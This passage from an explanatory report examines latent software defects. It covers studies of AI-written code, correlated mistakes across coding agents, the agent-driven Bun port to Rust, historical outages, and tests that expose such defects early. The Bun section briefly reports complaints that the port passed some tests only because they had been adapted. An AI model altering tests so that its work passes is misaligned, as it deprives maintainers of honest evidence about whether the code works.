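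According to He and colleagues, the evidence shows only that quality did not suddenly drop. The share of requests that reversed an earlier change went down slightly. In the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written request merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature there. The researchers warn that these short-term measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

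The number of requests per reviewer roughly doubled, and the share of requests on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The decline in human comments matters for latent defects because a careful reader, unlike a canary, can notice a leap-day mistake on any day of the year. The study doesn't show whether automatic reviewers are better or worse than people at noticing such mistakes.

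Even if AI-written code had the same defect rate as the code it replaced, there would be more defects, because the total number of requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025. For example, if one request in 1,000 adds a latent defect and the company used to merge 2,000 requests a month (both figures are invented), the number of latent defects added would rise from two a month to about six. The requests also became larger, so a constant defect rate per line would give a bigger increase.

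### Surveys and vendors' figures

Evidence on releases and incidents is less favourable than the company's revert rate, but also weaker. According to Woodruff, DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, found in 2025 that teams that used more AI delivered more but had less stable releases. Stability here roughly means that few releases fail or need urgent repair. The finding is a correlation, so it does not show that AI-written code caused the failures. Teams that release more often may also give each release less attention.

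The most alarming numbers come from companies with something to sell.

| Vendor | What it sells | Sample | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faros AI | Measurement of engineering teams | About 22,000 developers | Production incidents per pull request up 242.7% in teams that use AI heavily |
| CodeRabbit | Automatic code review | 470 open-source pull requests | 10.83 issues in the average AI-generated request, 6.45 in the average human one |
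| Undo | Debugging tools | 300 senior engineering leaders | 81% had an incident linked to AI coding tools within six months |

The first two figures come from Woodruff's summary. A 242.7% increase means 3.4 times as many incidents per request, which is hard to reconcile with the steady revert rate that He and colleagues found. Both findings could be right, because an incident does not always lead to a revert and the companies differ. CodeRabbit's result is closer to the academic studies' results, but an "issue" can be anything from a serious fault to a style problem.

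*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes Undo's July and August 2026 survey of leaders at large British and American companies with complex, critical software. In the survey, 81% reported at least one incident in six months linked to the use of AI coding tools. That figure would include an agent deleting a database as well as a defect in merged code, and a company needs only one incident to be counted, whether it merged a thousand changes or a hundred thousand. The survey's finding that an estimated 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before engineers fully understand it may be more relevant to latent defects.

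### Tests for date, leak and rounding faults

A more direct test would be to ask current models for code that handles dates, connections or running totals, then run it under the conditions that trigger latent defects. There is very little published evidence from such tests.

Two studies test how well models reason about time, but they ask for answers rather than programs. *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) asked models to work out times in different places. The best performer was Llama3-70B, which Meta released in 2024. A researcher examined 200 of its wrong answers on the hardest task and found that 48.2% used the wrong UTC offset for at least one place and another 25.3% mishandled daylight-saving time.

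*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested seven models on questions such as what time it is one minute after 1:59 a.m. on the night the clocks go forward (3:00 a.m.). Even after extra training on such questions, the models got 74.6% to 86.6% of the benchmark's artificial examples exactly right. On a separate set of 500 questions, they scored 36.6% to 45.2%. At least one of the seven was a small model from 2024, so these scores are not a good guide to how the strongest coding agents perform.

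A model that can't calculate the time in Auckland can still write a correct program that gets it from a reliable library. Conversely, a model that explains leap years correctly might still write a certificate program that calculates the expiry date by adding one to the year, as Microsoft's programmers did.

*Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) comes closer to a test for leaks. It used an automatic checker to look for files and network connections that Java programs written by five models open but might not close. The checker found 54 cases in code by Claude Sonnet 4, 50 for Llama 3.2 90B and 25 for GPT-4o. All three models are now at least a year old. The counts don't show which model is most prone to this mistake, because a model that writes longer programs has more chances to make it.

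A sketch shows how such a fault can stay latent:

```java
Connection c = pool.getConnection();   // borrows a database connection
int total = readTotal(c);              // if this fails, the next line never runs
c.close();                             // returns the connection to the pool
```

The program returns every connection as long as `readTotal` succeeds. Suppose it fails once in a million requests, the machine handles 100 requests a second, and the pool holds 50 connections. The program then loses one connection about every 2.8 hours. After the 12 hours that AWS watches its first region, about four are missing and customers notice nothing. The pool runs out after nearly six days, unless someone restarts the program before then. In Java, opening the connection in a "try-with-resources" block prevents this, because the block closes the connection even after a failure.

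The checker finds the missing protection by reading the code, so it can do this before any failure occurs. But it can't measure how often the failure occurs, and some of the cases it reports may never cause trouble. None of these three studies tested for rounding errors that accumulate, such as the one in the Patriot's clock.

### Why revert rates say little about latent defects

Counts of reverts and fixes, like incident reports, leave out any defect that has not yet been triggered. The table compares how long three of the studies followed the code with how long some of the defects described in earlier sections stayed hidden after release.

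| Study | Time followed after merging | A defect it could have counted | A defect it would have missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He and colleagues | 14 days at most | Google Cloud's quota check, 14 days | Fastly's bug, 27 days |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | 30 days | Fastly's bug, 27 days | The macOS counter, 49.7 days |
| Xia and Miller | 180 days, for the bug-fix figures | CrowdStrike's mismatch, 142 days | The Boeing 787 counter, 248 days |

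Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week, but this gives no estimate of how many rare faults remain. The July fix that later brought down Microsoft 365 would have counted as a success in a 30-day study.

None of these studies can measure leap-day defects. Nearly all the agent-written code they examined is newer than 29 February 2024, so it has never run on a real leap day. The counts of reverts and fixes would look the same whether the code had many such defects or almost none.

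Early failures are a poor guide to latent defects, even if the two usually rise and fall together, because agents may change the ratio of one to the other. Suppose 10,000 changes written by people contain 200 faults that show up within a month and 20 latent ones. An agent that runs the tests repeatedly before it submits a change might cut the early faults to 150, which would lower the revert rate by a quarter. But it might leave 40 latent faults, twice as many as before, because its tests don't cover leap days or long running times.

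The reverse is also plausible. An agent may misunderstand what a customer wants more often than a colleague would, and cause 300 early faults, but it might leave only 10 latent ones if it knows the safe way to measure a duration or add a year. A company that compared the two agents by revert rate would wrongly choose the one that leaves more latent faults.

Xia and Miller checked whether the higher rate of corrections to agents' code changed after the first 21 days and found no clear difference, so the extra corrections don't seem to be limited to faults that appear immediately. However, most of the later corrections probably still concern faults that ordinary use exposes, and the study covers only 13 months.

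The finding that supervised agents' code lasts longer is also ambiguous. Programmers may leave a line alone because it works well, or because they have had no reason to look at it. Rewriting a line can remove a latent defect by accident, so a defect in a line that nobody touches is more likely to still be there when the conditions that trigger it occur.

A study that tracks only added lines of code can also miss a fault. The fault in the Patriot missile system was in lines that programmers left unchanged when they corrected others, so such a study would not have found it. Engineers writing incident reports may record the trigger, such as a traffic peak, without finding out who or what wrote the faulty code months earlier.

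Longer studies would help only if they were also much larger. Suppose that one human change in 1,000 contains a latent defect and that agents' changes contain one twice as often. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 95% confidence level, researchers would need about 23,500 changes from each group, and they would have to follow all of them until the conditions that trigger the defects had occurred. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared 2,012 changes by agents with 4,063 by people, which was enough to detect a difference in faults that affect a few changes per hundred.

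## Could coding agents put the same latent defect into many systems?

Researchers who compare agents' code with people's usually count the faults in each change. These counts don't show whether different companies have the same faults. If agents made half as many mistakes as people but made the same ones everywhere, each company would have fewer failures, but a single defect could cause failures at far more companies at once.

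The argument that agents could cause such a morning has four premises:

1. Agents repeat the same faults in many separate projects.
2. These faults cause no visible failure during bake time.
3. One trigger reaches many of the faulty systems at about the same time.
4. The failures do harm faster than engineers can repair them.

The argument depends on all four conditions. If agents made different mistakes in different projects, failures would stay isolated. If the faults showed early, canary checks would catch them. If the faults were triggered at different times, most companies' systems would be working at any given moment. If repairs took minutes, even a simultaneous failure would do little damage.

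### Do separate programmers make the same mistakes?

Engineers faced this question long before coding agents existed, when they used N-version programming. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978, and its high cost kept it mostly within safety-critical systems. The method relies on the versions failing independently. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million.

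In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and told them not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the main experiment, which ran it on a million more.

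Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, only about 126 tests would have had multiple failures.

Four programmers made the same subtle mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic but failed in borderline cases because the computer's precision was limited. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest one possible reason, which is that compilers and tests tend to catch individual programmers' slips but miss misconceptions that many programmers share. If they are right, the faults that survive testing are more alike than the faults programmers initially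 make.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complain that these critics misdescribed it. Their own conclusion was modest because they had tested only one short program and did not know whether the result would hold for other programs.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. On a million further inputs, 27 of these programs never failed. But on 429 of the inputs, at least two programs failed, while about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

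Most of the failing programs made the same geometry mistake. The specification required the programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

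Different agents made the same mistake, in different languages. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The 429 shared failures are 3.7 times the expected number, compared with ten times for the students. This ratio depends heavily on how reliable each program is, so it is a poor measure of how alike the errors are. Among the agents' Pascal programs alone, the ratio is 155.

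Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Voting hid the failures of the worst program, which failed 10,469 times on its own, but some groups still failed on 419 inputs because two of their members shared a fault.

Language models also share wrong answers outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares hundreds of models on standard test questions and finds that they often choose the same wrong answer. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no announced link between them. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, so as models improve, their remaining mistakes may become more alike.

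*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Multiple-choice tests probably overstate how often coding agents would make the same mistake, because each question has only a few wrong answers, one of them often tempting, while a program can go wrong in many more ways.

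There is good evidence that models' errors are correlated, but much less on how strongly this affects ordinary commercial code. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) notes that earlier research mostly measured whether generated programs were correct, varied and well written, not whether they failed together. Ron and colleagues ran each combination only once, so their experiment can't show how often one model repeats a mistake for different customers. They also used a specification that has been public for decades, so the models may have learned from published solutions.

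### How one fault reaches many programs

A coding model can put the same defect into many systems, because developers who separately ask it for the same date calculation may get nearly identical code.

Agents also copy mistakes from existing code, because they usually imitate the surrounding code when they add a feature. Models learn from public code as well, some of which earlier models wrote, so a new model can repeat an earlier model's mistakes.

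Many projects contain an instruction file that an agent reads before each task, and developers often adapt this file from somebody else's. A line such as "store times as a 32-bit number of seconds" would give every project that uses the file the same failure in 2038. Agents can also put a fault in a library, or choose the same faulty library for many customers.

These channels leave engineers with very different amounts of work once somebody discovers the fault.

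| Channel | What the faulty programs share | How engineers could find them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model's habits | Only the model | Examine all the code it wrote |
| Copied code | A passage, perhaps with changes | Search for the passage and its variants |
| Instruction files | A rule | Look for projects that used the rule |
| Libraries | The library | Check each program's list of libraries |

### The port of Bun

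Bun is a toolkit for running programs written in JavaScript and TypeScript, languages used for websites and much other software. Anthropic bought it in December 2025. In May 2026 its founder used coding agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) says in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the agents, about 64 of them at peak, translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. He thinks three engineers would have needed about a year.

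Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. The agents followed it for all 1,448 files, so a wrong rule could have repeated the same fault throughout the program. When something went wrong, Sumner changed the process that generated the code instead of repairing lines by hand, so corrections could spread just as widely. Two other copies of Claude checked each change for faults, but they ran the same model that wrote the code and may have been prone to some of the same mistakes. The finished program also had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks on each platform.

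By 8 July the team knew of 19 regressions (faults that the Zig version didn't have) and had fixed all of them. Several caused failures only under particular conditions.

| Fault in the Rust version | When it caused a failure |
| --- | --- |
| A temporary number left in the code cut a limit from 8.4 million stored file names to 270,272 | In very large projects |
| A text conversion could not handle an odd number of bytes | When text in a format with two-byte units had a stray extra byte |
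| A necessary step was inside a check that Rust omits from release builds | In release builds, but not in the debug builds used for development |

A port that reproduces a program's behaviour exactly will also reproduce its latent defects. The Zig code had an older mistake, where it went one place too far in a list, and the agents copied it. The lower limit also exposed this mistake, because it let real projects reach the faulty line.

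The port also removed faults. Zig programmers have to remember to release memory, while Rust usually releases it automatically. In a test, after 2,000 builds of the same project, the last Zig version was using 6.7 GB of memory and the Rust version 0.6 GB.

The new code reached many users before its first stable release, which Bun (2026) dates to 20 August. Claude Code had run on it since 17 June, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside Claude Code and concluded that the port was running on millions of devices. Prisma, which hosts other companies' programs, ran them on a pre-release version because the old version had leaked memory and failed to recover connections. A defect in Bun could therefore affect people who don't know that the software they use depends on it.

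Bun says version 1.4.1 fixed 202 issues, and on 10 October Sumner (2026) listed another 166 in *Bun v1.4.3*. These totals include issues of every kind, so they don't show how many mistakes the port introduced. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports complaints that the Rust version passed some tests only because somebody had adapted them, and that users had found errors absent from the Zig version. Sumner says the team didn't skip or delete any tests, but this doesn't rule out that it changed some.

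In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a disappointed user, counts 15,800 commits by a bot in one month and 790 by Sumner. If these numbers are typical, people now read a smaller share of Bun's code changes. A few months of use can expose a limit that large projects reach, but the Rust version has not yet run on a leap day, so a defect triggered by that date could still be undetected.

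### The same average, a different risk

If 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance of having the same date fault in their software, on average 100 will have it, whether or not their mistakes are correlated. If the mistakes are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, and the number will almost certainly be between 70 and 130.

Now suppose that all the companies use one model. There is a 2% chance that this model has the habit that produces the fault, and if it does, half the companies get the fault. Each company's chance is still 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%, and the average number of affected companies is still 100. But 98% of the time no company has the fault, and 2% of the time about 5,000 do. If the companies were instead divided equally among five models, each with its own 2% chance of the habit, a widespread fault would be more likely but would usually affect about 1,000 companies.

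| Source of the fault | Average number of companies affected | Chance that no company is affected | Usual number if any are affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent mistakes | 100 | Practically zero | About 100 |
| Five models | 100 | 90% | About 1,000 |
| One model | 100 | 98% | About 5,000 |

Each company faces the same 1% risk in every row, so it has little reason of its own to avoid the most popular model. The difference between rows matters to anyone who depends on many companies, such as an insurer, a government or a hospital with hundreds of suppliers.

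The correlation also makes past experience misleading. If one model had an independent 2% chance of such a habit each year, there would be about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of ten years without trouble, and people could easily conclude that there was no danger.

### What 10,000 clean canaries prove

Suppose that all 10,000 companies run their canaries on ordinary days and every canary passes. Because none of the canaries included a leap day, each was as likely to pass with a leap-day fault as without one. Each pass therefore multiplies the odds of the fault by 1, and so do all 10,000 together. The chance that the model tends to write this fault stays at 2%.

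Suppose 5,000 companies have the same fault, triggered by a rare input that appears in one request in a million, and each company's canary handles 100,000 requests. A single canary would probably miss the fault, but about 475 of the 5,000 would trigger it. Engineers who could compare results from all the canaries would find the fault quickly. But each company sees only its own results, and most engineers would probably dismiss one strange failure in 100,000 requests.

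The second premise therefore holds for defects triggered by a date or by running for longer than any canary does. It is weaker for defects triggered by rare inputs, because many people have a chance to notice a shared fault, and the first to notice it can warn the rest.

A model's bad coding habits can also last longer if they cause no early failures. If a model habitually writes code that crashes at once, customers will complain and its developer can train the habit away, but customers won't complain before 2028 about a defect that does no harm until then.

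### Which triggers strike many systems together

A memory leak usually interrupts service at different companies at different times. Suppose 5,000 companies have a leak that causes a one-hour outage every 30 days (720 hours). If their restarts are unrelated, about seven companies are out of service at any moment (5,000/720), and customers might never notice a pattern.

A leap-day fault could stop all 5,000 at midnight UTC. If their programs used local time, the failures would spread over 26 hours as the date began in each time zone.

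Some events can make separate systems fail around the same time. If thousands of companies install an urgent security update on the same weekend, their machines restart within two days of one another, and a counter that overflows 49.7 days after a restart will overflow on all of them within the same two-day span. One supplier can send a rare input to many systems at once, as CrowdStrike did with its detection file. An overload can spread from one company to another if customers move to a competitor whose software has the same weakness.

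An attacker can also make a rare input common. Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to write logs, or records of what a program has done. From 2013 it had a feature that looked up extra information when a log message contained certain text. In December 2021 it became widely known that outsiders could use this feature to run their own code on somebody else's server, a flaw called Log4Shell. The attacker only had to get the right text into a log, for instance by entering it as a user name.

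Ordinary customers had no reason to enter such text, so a canary would have passed on almost any day in those eight years. Within days of the announcement, attackers were sending it to servers worldwide. The older internet addressing system, still widely used, has about 4.3 billion addresses, so a computer sending a million messages a second could in principle try them all in 72 minutes. The chance that a vulnerable server would receive the trigger rose from almost zero to almost one, although nobody had changed its software.

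Companies could search for Log4j by name, though many had trouble finding out which of their products contained it. If a model had written a similar flaw separately into thousands of programs, companies would have had no name to search for. Differences between the programs would hinder attackers too, because the same malicious message might not work on all of them. But an attacker can ask the same model for similar programs and study the mistakes it usually makes.

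### The millennium bug

The millennium bug, or Y2K, is the best precedent for one habit putting the same defect into many programs. For decades, programmers saved scarce memory by storing only the last two digits of a year, so on 1 January 2000 their programs could mistake the new year for 1900. These programmers worked for thousands of employers and most had never met, but they had faced the same memory limits and learned from the same examples.

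Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the problem before the date, according to common estimates, and few serious failures occurred that night.

Some people conclude that the year 2000 repairs worked, because engineers who set the clocks of test systems forward beforehand found many faults that would have caused failures. Others conclude that the danger was exaggerated, because Italy, Russia and many small businesses prepared late or spent relatively little and also had few serious failures. Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries depended less on computers and that much of their software came from suppliers who had already corrected it.

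Both explanations are probably partly right. Engineers found real faults in testing, and some would have been expensive in large banks and government agencies. But the experience of those who did little suggests that many of the remaining faults caused small problems that staff could fix once they appeared.

After the start of 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. The error went unnoticed for several months, and more than 150 women received wrong estimates of the risk that their babies would have Down's syndrome. Some Y2K repairs also created a new latent defect. Many programmers used a shortcut called windowing, which treats low two-digit years as 20xx and high ones as 19xx. A program that read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 could mistake 2020 for 1920.

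The success of the Y2K repairs is only limited reassurance about coding agents. Engineers knew about the Y2K fault and its date years in advance and could search for two-digit years, whereas nobody has a list of the mistakes that agents repeat. But if the danger of Y2K was exaggerated, that is real evidence against the fourth premise, because a fault can then be very common and strike on a single day without doing much lasting harm.

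### Could engineers repair the damage in time?

Systems that failed because of a shared defect would probably recover. Companies use different systems, so some will keep working. Once engineers have corrected a program, they can quickly copy it to a million machines. People can also use telephones, paper and cash for a while. Google, Microsoft and Fastly ended their outages within about a day, and CrowdStrike had nearly all its customers' machines working again within ten days.

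Coding agents could make repairs even faster. Once an engineer finds a leap-day mistake, an agent can search millions of lines for similar mistakes and propose corrections the same day. Y2K repairs took years partly because people had to do most of that work themselves.

But recovery slows down if every affected company needs help at once. Suppose specialists can repair 50 companies a day. If 100 companies have a fault, the average wait is about one day, and together they lose about 100 days of service. If 5,000 have it, the average wait is 50 days, and they lose 250,000 days of service. This outcome has a 2% chance in the one-model example, so the expected loss is 5,000 days. That is 50 times the loss from independent mistakes, although the average number of affected companies is the same.

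This calculation assumes that each company needs its own fix. A fault in a shared library is easier to repair because one fix works for every company, though each still has to install it. Log4j's developers published a fix within days, but it was incomplete, and they had to release several more that month. In 2022 a US government review board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. Despite the slow repair, the board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw.

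A correction also has to reach the broken machine. CrowdStrike's file made many computers crash before they could download anything, so staff had to repair them one at a time. If a fault stops the network or the system that installs updates, engineers may have to repair every affected machine this way. The fault could also disable the tools they planned to use. Claude Code, for example, runs on Bun, so a date fault in Bun could stop it from working. Hurried repairs can cause further failures. In 2012, an untested repair by Azure's engineers disconnected seven clusters.

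Using different suppliers may give less protection than expected. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that when the required reliability is extremely high, experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. A company that switches to a competing supplier during an outage may find that a coding agent wrote the same defect into that supplier's software.

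Corrupted data is harder to fix than an outage. Suppose a program stores slightly wrong balances for 90 days before anyone notices, and the company keeps backups for 30 days. Every backup then contains wrong balances, and even a corrected program will calculate new balances from them, as would have happened with the Vancouver index. The company has to rebuild the data from original records, if it still has them. A visible crash can do less damage because it stops the program from writing more bad data.

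Manual work also has limits. Some hospitals worked on paper for a day during the Microsoft 365 outage, but a month would be harder, particularly if their pharmacies, laboratories and ambulance services had to do the same.

Some faults cause harm before anyone can repair them. The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day after the missile struck, and a pilot who loses all electrical generators cannot wait for an update. The fourth premise is therefore most plausible for software that controls physical equipment and for faults that damage records unnoticed. In ordinary office and web services, a shared fault could cause several days of severe disruption, but lasting harm would usually require damage to data or a failure of the repair system as well. Published figures on AI-written code come mainly from technology companies and open-source projects, so they give little indication of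 how much of it already runs in aircraft, hospitals or power stations.

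## Ways to find latent defects before their trigger arrives

Engineers can expose many latent defects early by creating the trigger themselves. The right test depends on the kind of trigger.

| Trigger | Test | Past defect it could have exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A date | Run a test copy with its clock set ahead | Azure's certificates, 2012 |
| A rare input | Generate large numbers of unusual inputs | CrowdStrike's missing 21st value, 2024 |
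| Accumulated running time | Run for days under speeded-up load, or start counters near their limits | The macOS network counter, 2026 |
| Accumulated numeric error | Compare results with a more precise calculation | The Patriot's clock, 1991 |
| Load and hardware | Overload the newest servers with some of them removed | Microsoft 365, 2026 |

### Setting the clock ahead

A team can copy its system to isolated machines, set their clocks to 23:50 on 28 February 2028 and let the programs run past midnight into the leap day. The testers also have to use the system during the test. On Azure's leap day, virtual machines that were already running had valid certificates, so a test that only left existing ones running would have passed.

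The machines cost little, but preparing the test takes work. Security certificates expire when the clock jumps ahead, and services with the correct time may reject messages that seem to come from the future. The team therefore has to shift the clock on every machine the program depends on, or replace outside services with simulated ones. But a simulated payment service may accept 29 February when the real one does not, and the test would miss that failure.

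Setting the clock past midnight doesn't insert a leap second, so that test wouldn't have exposed the 2012 Linux timer fault. Testers would have had to tell the kernel to insert one, since setting the clock cleared the fault. Leap smearing removes the leap second as a trigger, but it doesn't help with leap days.

### Generating unusual inputs

Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs, usually made by changing valid ones at random. Many fuzzers record which lines of code each input reaches, keep any input that reaches a new line, and change it further. The inputs gradually reach code that ordinary traffic seldom uses.

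A fuzzer that tries 1,000 combinations of settings a second can cover all the combinations of 20 on/off options in about 17 minutes. Thirty options would take 12 days, and forty about 35 years. Random testing often finds a defect sooner, because a defect rarely depends on every option. If three particular settings trigger it, one random combination in eight has all three, and 23 random combinations have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. Fastly's bug also needed particular circumstances, which a test of settings alone might not have reproduced.

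Fuzzers detect crashes easily, but they usually can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. A property-based test adds a rule that every answer must obey. This one uses Hypothesis, a free Python library, to test the faulty line from the leap-day example:

```python
from datetime import date
from hypothesis import given, settings, strategies as st

def expiry(start):
    return start.replace(year=start.year + 1)

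@settings(max_examples=10_000)
@given(st.dates(date(2000, 1, 1), date(2099, 12, 31)))
def test_lasts_one_year(start):
    assert (expiry(start) - start).days in (365, 366)
```

When Hypothesis picks a 29 February, `expiry` stops with an error and Hypothesis prints the date that caused it. Hypothesis tries 100 dates by default, and if it picks them evenly, the chance of including a 29 February is only about 7%. With 10,000 dates the chance is about 99.9%, and the test still takes only seconds.

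The rule can be too loose. In JavaScript, the same mistake silently turns 29 February 2012 into 1 March 2013, which is 366 days later, so it would pass this test. Somebody has to decide which date is correct before a test can check for it.

Generated inputs also avoid some habits of people who write tests by hand. All 12 of CrowdStrike's automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field. A generator that gave each field a wildcard or a specific value with equal probability would have put a specific value there in about half its tests.

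### Long runs and counters

A soak test runs a program for days without a restart while engineers watch its use of memory, connections and other resources. Extra load can shorten the test. The leak in the earlier example takes 56 hours to use up the spare memory at 100 requests a second, but 5.6 hours at 1,000.

The extra load helps only if the leak grows with the number of requests. Amazon's reporting agent leaked when it tried to contact a dead server, so customers' requests would not have sped it up, and a soak test with every server working would have found nothing. Testers also need to cause failures during the run. The earlier Java sketch loses a database connection whenever a particular step fails. If testers make that step fail once in 1,000 requests instead of once in a million, the pool of 50 connections runs out in about eight minutes instead of nearly six days.

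Programmers can start a counter of milliseconds close to its limit so that it overflows early, since extra load does not speed it up. The Linux kernel does this with a 32-bit count of clock ticks, which overflows five minutes after the machine starts, so even a one-hour canary tests the overflow. Testers can use this method only with counters they know about and can set. A customer who bought HPE's drives, for example, had no practical way to move their hour counters forward.

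A soak test occupies machines for days, so a team that releases daily can't finish one before each release. The team can test one version a week, but then some releases reach customers without a soak test.

### Comparing with a more precise calculation

A tester can find numeric drift without a long run by repeating a calculation with more digits and comparing the results. For example, a tester could have given the Patriot's old conversion routine a count of 3,600,000 ticks and gotten 359,999.6567 seconds instead of 360,000.

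That difference alone would not have shown how dangerous the fault was, because the Patriot could still track accurately as long as it converted both times the same way. The tester would also have had to compare the missile's predicted position.

A tester could also detect biased rounding while the error is still small, by comparing the total error after 1,000 updates with the total after 100,000. If the program rounds up about as often as down, the error typically becomes 10 times as large. If it always drops the extra digits, as the Vancouver index did, the error becomes 100 times as large.

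High-precision arithmetic can be many times slower than ordinary arithmetic, so a busy service might use it to check only a sample of its calculations. Comparing the ordinary and high-precision results also won't reveal a wrong formula, because both calculations would use it.

### Overloading the newest hardware

If Microsoft's labs had tested the newest servers, a machine like the 64-core one in the invented example would have fallen behind on its work while its cores still had spare capacity. That would have given testers a reason to look for a lock.

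Engineers should also remove some servers during the test and redirect their traffic to the rest, as a real failover would. This can expose a cascading failure, which a test of one server cannot. The newest servers are hard to set aside for testing because they are expensive and customers are waiting to use them. Engineers can run the test on live servers instead, but there may not be enough traffic to trigger the defect during a quiet hour, and testing during a busy hour puts customers at risk.

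Some faults depend on exact timing as well as load. NoisyTCP, a Linux fault disclosed in November 2026, is a race condition, meaning the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. An attacker can use it to crash a server by sending specially made network packets. iTnews' *Kernel-crashing NoisyTCP bug sat in Linux for 11 years* reports that virtual machines crashed within five seconds to two minutes, while a quiet physical server lasted about 14 hours against an attack tuned for it. The software that runs virtual machines can pause a processor halfway through an operation, which gives the other operation more time to interfere. Testers can create the same effect by adding delays to a program.

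### Testing the code that handles errors

Amazon's leak was in code that ran only after a connection had failed. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) found in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* that such code caused most of the worst failures in five widely used systems that store or process data on many machines. They randomly sampled 198 serious user-reported failures in Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access or data.

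In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the program had detected a minor error and then handled it wrongly. The same was true of only 25% of the other failures.

| Cause of the catastrophic failure | Share of the 48 |
| --- | --- |
| The program ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| It shut down the whole cluster over a minor error | 8% |
| The programmer had left a note such as "TODO" in unfinished code | 2% |
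| The error-handling code failed whenever it ran | 23% |
| The error-handling code had a more complex fault | 34% |
| Something other than error handling | 8% |

Simple tests or a careful review could easily have found the faults in the first four rows, which add up to 58%. One of the "TODO" notes was in a program running on 4,000 machines. When the program failed, the user had to log in to every machine to stop the stuck programs.

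Yuan and colleagues also built a checker, Aspirator, that finds the first three kinds of mistake by analyzing the code. In nine systems that had already been checked with other bug-finding tools, it found 121 new bugs and 379 examples of bad practice. Developers had confirmed or fixed 143 of these 500 findings by the time of publication.

A unit test can reproduce 77% of the 198 failures, and three machines are enough to reproduce 98%. But finding a failure in advance is much harder than reproducing a known one. More than three quarters of the failures needed at least two events, such as a write to a file and the start of a new machine. The order of events mattered in 88% of these cases, so testers would have to try a huge number of sequences.

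The study also found that 38% of the failures occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time. Testers can find many of these without running a long test. For example, HBase splits a table only when it has grown past a certain size, but a tester can force a split on the first day.

The sample included only failures that users had already reported, so it can't show how well simple tests find defects that nobody has triggered. HBase accounted for 21 of the 48 catastrophic failures, and other kinds of software may differ. Still, testing every error handler takes fewer resources than a week-long soak test, and it's a good place for most teams to start.

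### Limiting the harm

Some defects will pass all these tests. Companies that release data as well as code in stages can stop a defect like Google's or CrowdStrike's after it has reached only a few machines. An off-switch for new code helps when the trigger arrives later, if the team has kept the switch. A team that deletes its switches after 30 days would have had one for the defects at Google and Fastly, but not for those at CrowdStrike or Microsoft, which stayed hidden for months. But every extra switch adds combinations to test, and Cloudflare's 2025 outage began when engineers used one.

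A company can also keep some machines on an older version for several months. If Microsoft had done this on a tenth of its gateway servers, redirected traffic might still have overwhelmed those servers. But they would have failed later than the others and under heavier load, which would have drawn the engineers' attention to the July change. The older version needs its own security fixes, and both versions have to work with the same stored data. This would not have helped Azure in 2012, because the older version had the same leap-day fault.

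Staggering planned restarts limits the harm from slow leaks. Suppose 10,000 machines restart every 30 days, but a leak stops each one 20 days after its last restart. If they all restarted on the same day, they would fail together. If a thirtieth of them restarts each day, about 333 fail each day, and engineers can find the leak while most machines are still working.

### Old faults that AI has found

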